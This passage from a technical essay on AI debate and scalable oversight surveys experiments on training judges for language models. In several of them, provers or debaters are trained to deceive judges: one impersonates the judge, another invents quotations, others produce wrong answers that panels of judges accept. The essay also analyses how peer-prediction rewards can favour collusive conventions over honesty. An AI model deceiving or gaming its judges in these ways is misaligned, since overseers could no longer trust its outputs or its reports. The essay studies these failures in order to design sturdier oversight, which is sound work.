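Anil and colleagues tested the idea with small neural networks and images of 10 by 10 red and blue pixels. Each image contained a plus sign, and the verifier had to name its colour but could inspect only part of the image, with the prover telling it where to look. After training, they froze the verifier and trained the prover further to deceive it. The verifier still accepted true cases and almost never accepted false ones. For comparison, they trained another verifier on the same kind of correct labels but with a prover that always tried to help. When they trained a prover to deceive this verifier,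 it accepted every false case. Correct labels had not taught it to check the prover's claims, because the prover made no false claims during its training.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the approach to language models from the GPT-4 family solving school mathematics problems. In each round, they trained a small verifier to recognise correct solutions, using problems with known answers. They then trained a larger prover against it in two roles. The prover received more reward for correct and convincing solutions in the helpful role, and for wrong and convincing ones in the sneaky role. They added the new solutions, including the deceptive ones, to the verifier's training data for the next round.

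The sneaky prover needed more training in each round to find wrong solutions that the verifier would accept. Kirchner and colleagues also trained separate provers purely to attack the verifiers. When the verifier had about one hundredth of the prover's computing power, after the first round none of these attacks succeeded within 8,000 training steps. But a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, but could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause. If they are right, a judge that starts as a copy of the debaters will be harder to protect, even with an answer key.

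This training used the known answers twice, in the verifier's labels and in the prover's reward. Kirchner and colleagues describe this as the easier case and leave training with few or no such labels to future work.

### An estimator that hardly learned

A judge given outside labels may still fail to learn from them. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play the prover-estimator game of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in which Alice splits a claim into subclaims and Bob gives each a probability. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset with long passages. Another language model, the oracle, checked subclaims several times, and its majority answer on each became the label. Bob was trained to predict these labels using the Brier loss, and Alice was trained with reinforcement learning.

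The main experiment used a Llama model with 1 billion parameters for both players. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, with no clear upward trend. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and her behaviour hardly changed from the original model's. Runs with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters were no more successful. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter run, Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and Bob gave all of them probabilities near 50%.

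Guan and Hou describe the result as a collapse into degenerate or uninformative play, and argue that models cannot learn from the game's rewards by gradient descent. Their measurements fit a simpler explanation at least as well. Alice barely changed, so the players seem to have failed to learn the game at all, rather than settling on a bad convention and sticking to it.

The labels may have been part of the problem. They came from outside Bob's own verdicts, but language models still produced them, and Guan and Hou report that the resulting rewards were only weakly related to correctness. Guan and Hou also list small models, shallow debates and no direct training in how to split a claim as limitations. Their 8-billion-parameter run took four days to complete 120 rounds. They recommend checking the oracle and training Bob alone before training the two players together. This seems sensible,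 because their experiment doesn't show whether the problem was a fault in the game or a shortage of good labels and computing power.

### Labels from how the answers were made

In J-Zero, the Challenger and Solver system of Chu and colleagues, the judge learns from labels based on how the system produced each answer, rather than from its own verdicts or an answer key. With Challengers and Solvers of 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, J-Zero beat the strongest rival method by an average of 4.2 points on tasks with checkable answers and 8.0 points on open-ended tasks such as creative writing. A 4-billion-parameter version with a frozen judge kept pace with the full system for three rounds and then levelled off, finishing 1.66 points lower on checkable tasks and 4.44 points lower on open-ended ones. This is good evidence that updating the judge helped, at least for models of this size.

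All of this assumes that the way the answers were produced shows which one is better. Chu and colleagues tested this by asking Claude Opus 4.8, which played no part in the training, to compare the answers in each pair. Excluding ties, Claude at first agreed with 87.9% of the labels that ranked the Solver above the Challenger, but agreement fell to about 66% as the tasks became harder. In the first round, it agreed with only 21.1% of the subtask labels, which rank an answer assembled from parts above a direct one. The early Solver was too weak to solve the parts, so combining them made the answer worse. Agreement on these labels passed 50% in the fourth round and later reached 70 to 80%.

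By this measure, nearly four in five subtask labels were wrong at the start. The better labels from the other pairs would not necessarily have offset them, because a judge may recognise an answer assembled from parts and learn a separate preference for it. J-Zero got through this period, possibly because its judge was already competent and took only eight training steps per round. Removing the subtask labels lowered the final average by 1.64 points, so they helped overall.

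Although J-Zero's full name includes the phrase "zero data", its judge was competent from the start because it began as Skywork-Reward-V2, a model already trained to score answers. Chu and colleagues also used outside benchmark scores to decide when to stop training each system. The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that a good judge can keep up with an improving Solver for ten rounds without new labels from people. It does not test whether the labels it used instead could correct a judge that began with a false convention. They would probably do so only if training still improved the Solver's answers, and the Solver learns from that same judge.

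### Keeping the judge frozen

Developers can also avoid the feedback by not updating the judge, as Kenton and colleagues did in their mathematics experiments. A mistaken verdict still rewards the wrong debater, but the judge is not trained on it, so the judge's rule cannot drift or lock in further. However, the judge also keeps its initial errors, and the debaters have all of training to find them.

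A judge whose parameters are frozen can still behave differently as the debaters change. When Alice trained without an opponent, she learned to write comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

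Alice did not use these tricks when Bob was her opponent. Bob often pointed out real gaps in her reasoning, but he also quibbled over the wording of the problems. The researchers then weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Bob now mostly bluffed, inventing quotations and falsely claiming that Alice had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting Alice reply brought her accuracy almost back to its level with the stronger judge, so more debate can partly make up for a weaker judge.

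Kenton and colleagues also tried giving the outside labels to Bob instead of the judge. He learned to say accurately whether Alice's solution was correct when they rewarded him for doing so, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the frozen judge of the correct verdict. They suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too hard to change or too inconsistent for Bob to learn how to persuade it. If so, some of the outside labels have to go into training the judge, even when the critic is well informed.

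Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found a similar limit without training any models. They paired stronger debaters with weaker judges on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, a second model (the critic) agreed or disagreed with it, and the judge decided whether it was correct. The judge's score gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. In three of the five pairings, adding the critic raised that score by 7 to 16 percentage points, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two, the critic made no measurable difference.

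The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge did much less checking of its own when it had a critic's input. It tended to summarise the critic's objection as if it were testimony. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. Developers could still test for both conditions before debate training, using far fewer problems with known answers than they would need to train the judge.

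## Independent judges and the limits of rewarding agreement

A developer without an answer key could ask several judges to rule on the same debate and score each verdict against the others. Kleros and UMA do something similar when they pay voters for siding with the majority. If the judges work separately and each knows something about the question, the facts are one possible reason for their verdicts to agree. Peer prediction schemes develop this idea by paying people according to how their reports relate to other people's when nobody can check the answers, for example when students grade each other's essays.

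### Two judges and four ways to agree

The following example uses invented numbers. Alice has the true answer in half of all debates, and Bob has it in the other half. Two judges read each debate separately. Each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If both report honestly, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

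If both always name Alice, they agree every time. Paying for agreement alone therefore favours the constant answer.

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, proposed subtracting the agreement that would have happened anyway. Suppose the judges name Alice in shares *h*₁ and *h*₂ of their other debates, with no debate in common. Each judge's reward for a debate they share is then

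1[the verdicts match] − [*h*₁*h*₂ + (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂)].

The term in square brackets is how often the judges would agree if their verdicts had nothing to do with the debate. For the last row of the table, we assume that Alice has the alphabetically earlier answer half the time, whether or not her answer is true.

| What both judges do | Agreement on the same debate | Agreement across different debates | Average reward |
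|---|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Always name Alice | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Judge honestly, then name the loser | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Name whoever has the alphabetically earlier answer | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The correction removes the reward for the uninformative convention, because judges who always name Alice agree as often on different debates as on the same one. It cannot distinguish honesty from the relabelled convention. The off-target convention earns nearly three times as much as honesty, because both judges can apply alphabetical order without error. Honest judges would earn 0.5 only if they were right every time.

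The alphabetical rule is also stable. If one judge follows it and the other starts ruling honestly, their verdicts match only half the time, and the honest judge's reward falls from 0.5 to 0. Honesty becomes even less attractive when one debater has the true answer more often. If Alice has it in 90% of debates, honest judges receive about 0.06, while judges who follow the alphabetical rule still receive 0.5.

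Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that no equilibrium rewards raters more than honest reporting with full effort. Their theorem does not cover the alphabetical rule. Their model assumes that a rater who makes no effort learns nothing about the task, so only the truth can correlate two raters' reports. That assumption suits raters who would otherwise guess at random, but debate judges can see each answer's spelling and length and who spoke first, and any of these could also correlate their verdicts.

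Dasgupta and Ghosh also find that any chance of comparison with a trusted rater, however small, makes honest effort "essentially the only equilibrium". The constant answer earns no reward, so a judge that switches to honesty gains whenever it is compared with the trusted rater. Conventions that earn high rewards are harder to remove. In the example, if the trusted rater is always right, a judge gains by abandoning the swapped names only when more than 37.5% of its comparisons are with that rater, and by abandoning the alphabetical rule only when more than 62.5% are.

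### Making honesty the best-paid equilibrium

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed the original peer prediction scheme in 2005. It treats each person's report as a forecast of someone else's report and pays according to the forecast's accuracy. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, by Kong, Ligett and Schoenebeck, illustrates the scheme with a restaurant that satisfies each customer with some fixed probability, equally likely to be any value between 40% and 80%. A satisfied customer should put the probability that another customer is satisfied at 62%, and a dissatisfied customer should put it at 57%. The scheme has these figures built in and uses them to turn each customer's report into the matching forecast.

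With a version of the Brier score in which higher is better, and with everyone else honest, a satisfied customer expects 0.530 for telling the truth and 0.524 for lying, while a dissatisfied customer expects 0.509 for telling the truth and 0.503 for lying. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, though the margins are small. But if every customer claims to be satisfied, each receives 0.715, compared with an average of about 0.52 when everyone is honest.

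Kong and colleagues correct this in two steps. They first choose the scoring rule so that honesty pays more than every other equilibrium in which reports depend on experience. For some restaurants, this means paying more when two people agree on the less common answer. They then fine each person whenever all the others give the same report. Nobody can avoid this fine by changing their own report, so it doesn't change their incentives, but it does make the constant equilibria less profitable.

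The result holds only under strict conditions. The scheme requires knowing how likely each answer is and how strongly people's experiences are related. One answer must also be more common than the other, because otherwise the scheme cannot detect whether the two names have been swapped. There must be enough people that they rarely all agree by chance. In one unfavourable case, 30 people are enough, but no version works with two. The example fails the last two conditions because it has only two judges and the answers are equally common.

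A debate developer would also need data to estimate the scheme's probabilities. If the data came from the judges' past verdicts, a false convention could shape the scheme meant to prevent it. And, as in Dasgupta and Ghosh's model, each person observes only what they are asked about.

### Cues that every judge can see

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, drop that assumption. A student who grades an essay can read it carefully, which takes effort, or glance at its length and count the grammatical errors. The glance may reveal little about quality, but every grader who takes it sees the same thing. The paper considers schemes that use no advance knowledge of how the graders' observations are related, which covers most schemes in the literature.

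They prove that every such scheme has settings where all the graders are better off reporting an easily observed cue than grading carefully. Of any two observations, one pays at least as much as the other when everyone reports it. The proof considers a setting where that observation takes no effort and the other is the careful judgement. Payments depend only on the reports, so they stay the same, and the graders save the effort of reading.

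The cue doesn't have to be an ordinary visible feature. Gao and colleagues point out that graders could apply a hash function to an essay's description. A hash function turns text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. If graders all chose marks this way, they would agree perfectly, and their marks would vary from essay to essay without depending on quality.

### Spot checks with and without peer prediction

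Gao and colleagues then add spot checks, in which a trusted grader marks a random sample of the essays and the scheme pays students for matching those marks. For the unchecked essays, the scheme can either use peer prediction or pay every student the same flat amount. Peer prediction uses more information, but they prove that it does not reduce the number of checks needed in any scheme of this type that they know of. A scheme with peer prediction needs at least as many checks to make honesty the best-paid equilibrium as one with the flat payment needs to make honesty each student's best choice whatever the others do.

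The earlier pair of judges show how large the difference can be. Suppose careful judging costs each of them 0.03, perhaps because developers penalise long reasoning. Spot checks compare a verdict with an answer key and subtract chance agreement as before, so an honest verdict earns 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 on average and an alphabetical one earns 0. Let *p* be the share of debates that developers check. With a flat payment for the rest, honesty is worth the effort if

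0.3*p* > 0.03,

which means checking more than 10% of debates. If the unchecked debates use Dasgupta and Ghosh's reward instead, honesty pays both judges more than the alphabetical rule only if

0.3*p* + 0.18(1 − *p*) − 0.03 > 0.5(1 − *p*),

which means checking more than 56%. The peer prediction payments reward the alphabetical rule more than honesty, so the checks first have to make up the difference.

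In judge training, a flat payment has the same effect as leaving out the unchecked debates, because a constant reward provides no training signal. Peer prediction could still help where no low-effort cue is available. The theorem concerns players who respond perfectly to incentives and does not cover how many examples a neural network needs to judge well. Gao and colleagues report that a peer grading system with spot checks and flat payments worked in a large university class over three years.

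### Peer prediction for language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to language models. Several models, called participants, answer the same question. Another model, called the expert, estimates how likely it is that participant *t* would give its answer *A*ₜ, both before and after reading participant *s*'s answer *A*ₛ. Participant *s* then earns

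log Pr(*A*ₜ | *A*ₛ) − log Pr(*A*ₜ),

which is the improvement in the expert's forecast. The expert can be far weaker than the participants, because it only has to notice that one answer makes another more likely.

In the main training experiment, the team fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores over answers with low ones. The questions came from a set of about 37,000 across 85 subjects, and the training never used the correct answers. The expert had only 135 million parameters. The model recovered most of the accuracy it had lost and did better than a model trained on direct ratings from a 7-billion-parameter judge.

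Small experts were also better at detecting deception than large ones. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a strong expert can work out the answer by itself, so the participants' answers affect its forecasts less. In a separate test, the correlation between scores and correctness was 0.19 with an expert of 0.5 billion parameters, −0.04 with one of 3 billion and −0.16 with one of 7 billion. Direct ratings from a 7-billion-parameter judge had a correlation of 0.24. Qiu and colleagues note that correlations between a continuous score and a right-or-wrong label tend to be low, but this does not explain the negative signs. The correlation between average scores and average accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

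The researchers also varied how many of four participants they told to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the scores penalised a single deceiver but rewarded deception when there were two or three. With a much smaller expert, the scores still favoured honesty with two deceivers and were mixed with three. Small experts also produced scores that favoured honesty in a test with three honest and three deceptive models from different families, so the method does more than reward the majority.

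In the training experiment, however, three of the four participants were honest, so the result shows that peer prediction can bring a dishonest model back into line with mostly honest ones, but not that a group of judges could abandon a false convention they all share. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems deal with one model deceiving alone and leave collusion to future work. The theorems also assume that each participant knows nothing about the question beyond its own answer. If an expert had learned how the example's two judges report, their average reward per debate would be 0.10 bits for honesty or swapped names, zero for always naming Alice, and one bit for the alphabetical rule.

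*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) uses a different score, based on the determinant of a table of how often each pair of reports occurs together. The determinant is zero when the reports are unrelated. This score ranks the four conventions in the same order as before. In the example, the determinant is 0.09 for honesty, 0 for the constant answer, 0.09 for swapped names (ignoring its sign) and 0.25 for the alphabetical rule.

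*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) has several models answer in turn and treats the last answer as the group's conclusion. Each earlier response influences training according to how well it predicts that conclusion. This could help if the models know different things and the last one combines them well. But if the models share a mistake, the responses that contain it will predict the conclusion best.

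### How many judges a panel is worth

Shared mistakes therefore matter as much as shared cues. Suppose the two judges in the example are still right 80% of the time, but both misjudge the same 20% of debates. Their honest verdicts always match, so Dasgupta and Ghosh's reward rises from 0.18 to 0.5, even though neither judge has become more accurate and the second verdict adds no information to the first.

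A standard formula estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the effective number is

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ].

*SynthAVE* (2026) applies this to 21 judge configurations that check product information for online shops. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. With that correlation, a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.8. Choosing judges from different model families helped, because the average correlation was 0.34 between families and 0.53 within a family. The panel also did better than any single member.

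*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found less benefit from using a panel. It tested nine judges from seven families on questions about how sentences relate to each other, each labelled by 100 people. The panel was worth 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes and did not meaningfully outperform its best member. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.51 independent votes, even when all ten agreed. Model family, prompt style and training seed did not account for the shared errors. Pairs of judges that differed only in training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 for pairs of different models.

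All three tested judges on fixed material. In debate training, debaters look for whatever the judges will accept, so errors the judges share could become more common.

### Wrong answers that persuade every family

In a single-author preprint, Zhou tested this possibility with the school mathematics experiment in which the judge's pass rate rose to 94% while accuracy stayed near 20%. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each training question with its reasoning suppressed. Two rounds of training taught it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected.

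Zhou then gave the wrong answers to judges that had taken no part in the training. The share that each accepted rose in every case:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters (the trained model's own judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen, Llama and Gemma, all three accepting | 44% | 55% |

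These figures are from the three-family panel's best run. Across three runs, the panel accepted an average of 65% of wrong answers after training. In the run shown, all three judges accepted the same 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected if their errors were independent. Training seems to have created some of this overlap, because no judge had accepted the earlier answers to 117 of those questions.

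When Zhou rewarded the model for satisfying all three judges on the panel at once, the share of its wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by the 14-billion-parameter judge, which was not part of the reward, rose from 56% to 85%. The model's accuracy did not change.

Zhou's explanation is that every judge was responding to how plausible an answer looked. If each judge is more likely to accept a more plausible answer, so is any panel in which an extra vote to accept never causes a rejection. Requiring two votes or all three only changes how plausible a wrong answer has to be to be accepted, and training can keep making wrong answers more plausible.

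The size of the effect depends on how often the model is wrong, because the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy cannot exceed the model's error rate. When Zhou let the model reason at length, the gap after training was about 9 percentage points instead of 74. In a repetition with a Gemma model, the judge's pass rate rose sharply in only three of five runs. Zhou does not extend these findings to debate.

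### Making the judge answer first

Telling the judge to solve each problem itself, and to reject answers when unsure, did not help much. It still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers in a sample of 128 questions. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the one it was shown, and to accept only if the two matched. False acceptances fell to 1.2%, although the judge could see the other answer throughout. A Llama judge under the same rule accepted 3.5% of wrong answers.

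A stricter form of the rule, which hid the other answer completely, also worked as a training reward. Over two rounds and three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The better reward prevented the model from learning to deceive the judge, but the model's accuracy at mathematics stayed roughly the same.

Zhou derives a limit on the errors of a judge that reaches its answer independently. Such a judge accepts a wrong answer only if it makes exactly the same mistake itself, so

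Pr[accepts | the answer is wrong] ≤ 1 − *c*,

where *c* is the share of these problems that the judge solves correctly. The Qwen judge solved 93%, which puts the limit at 7%. Its 71.9% rate under the earlier instruction is far above this, so the answer on display must have been influencing its supposedly independent solution.

Requiring a judge to commit to its own solution first is useful only when the judge can solve the problem. Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding tasks and let judges choose among them, then measured the gap between how often a judge accepted its chosen program and how often that program passed hidden tests. When an 8-billion-parameter judge had to commit to a solution first, the gap fell from 38 to 23 percentage points. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap rose from 59 to 64 points.

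The mathematics experiment was also unusually favourable to the method, because a judge that could solve 93% of the problems was marking answers that were right only 20% of the time. Debate is meant for the opposite situation, where the debaters know more than the judge. Questions with only two possible answers are also harder for the method, because any two wrong answers must match, whereas wrong answers to a sum often differ. A judge that can answer 60% of such questions correctly on its own would accept 40% of the wrong answers.

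A debate judge that commits to an answer before reading the speeches also can't use them to improve that answer. Committing first is better suited to the last step of a recursive debate, because the judge should be able to check that step alone. In the dispute over the list of numbers, the judge would add 8 and 6 and write down 14 before looking at Alice's 15.

If the judge is also trained with its own committed answers as labels, the problem of self-reference returns. The judge could learn to commit to 1 every time, like the model that Shafayat and colleagues trained on its own majority votes. It would then accept 1 whenever that answer came up. The accuracy of Shafayat and colleagues' model began to fall only after at least 400 training steps, whereas Zhou's runs had at most 96 steps in each of two rounds.
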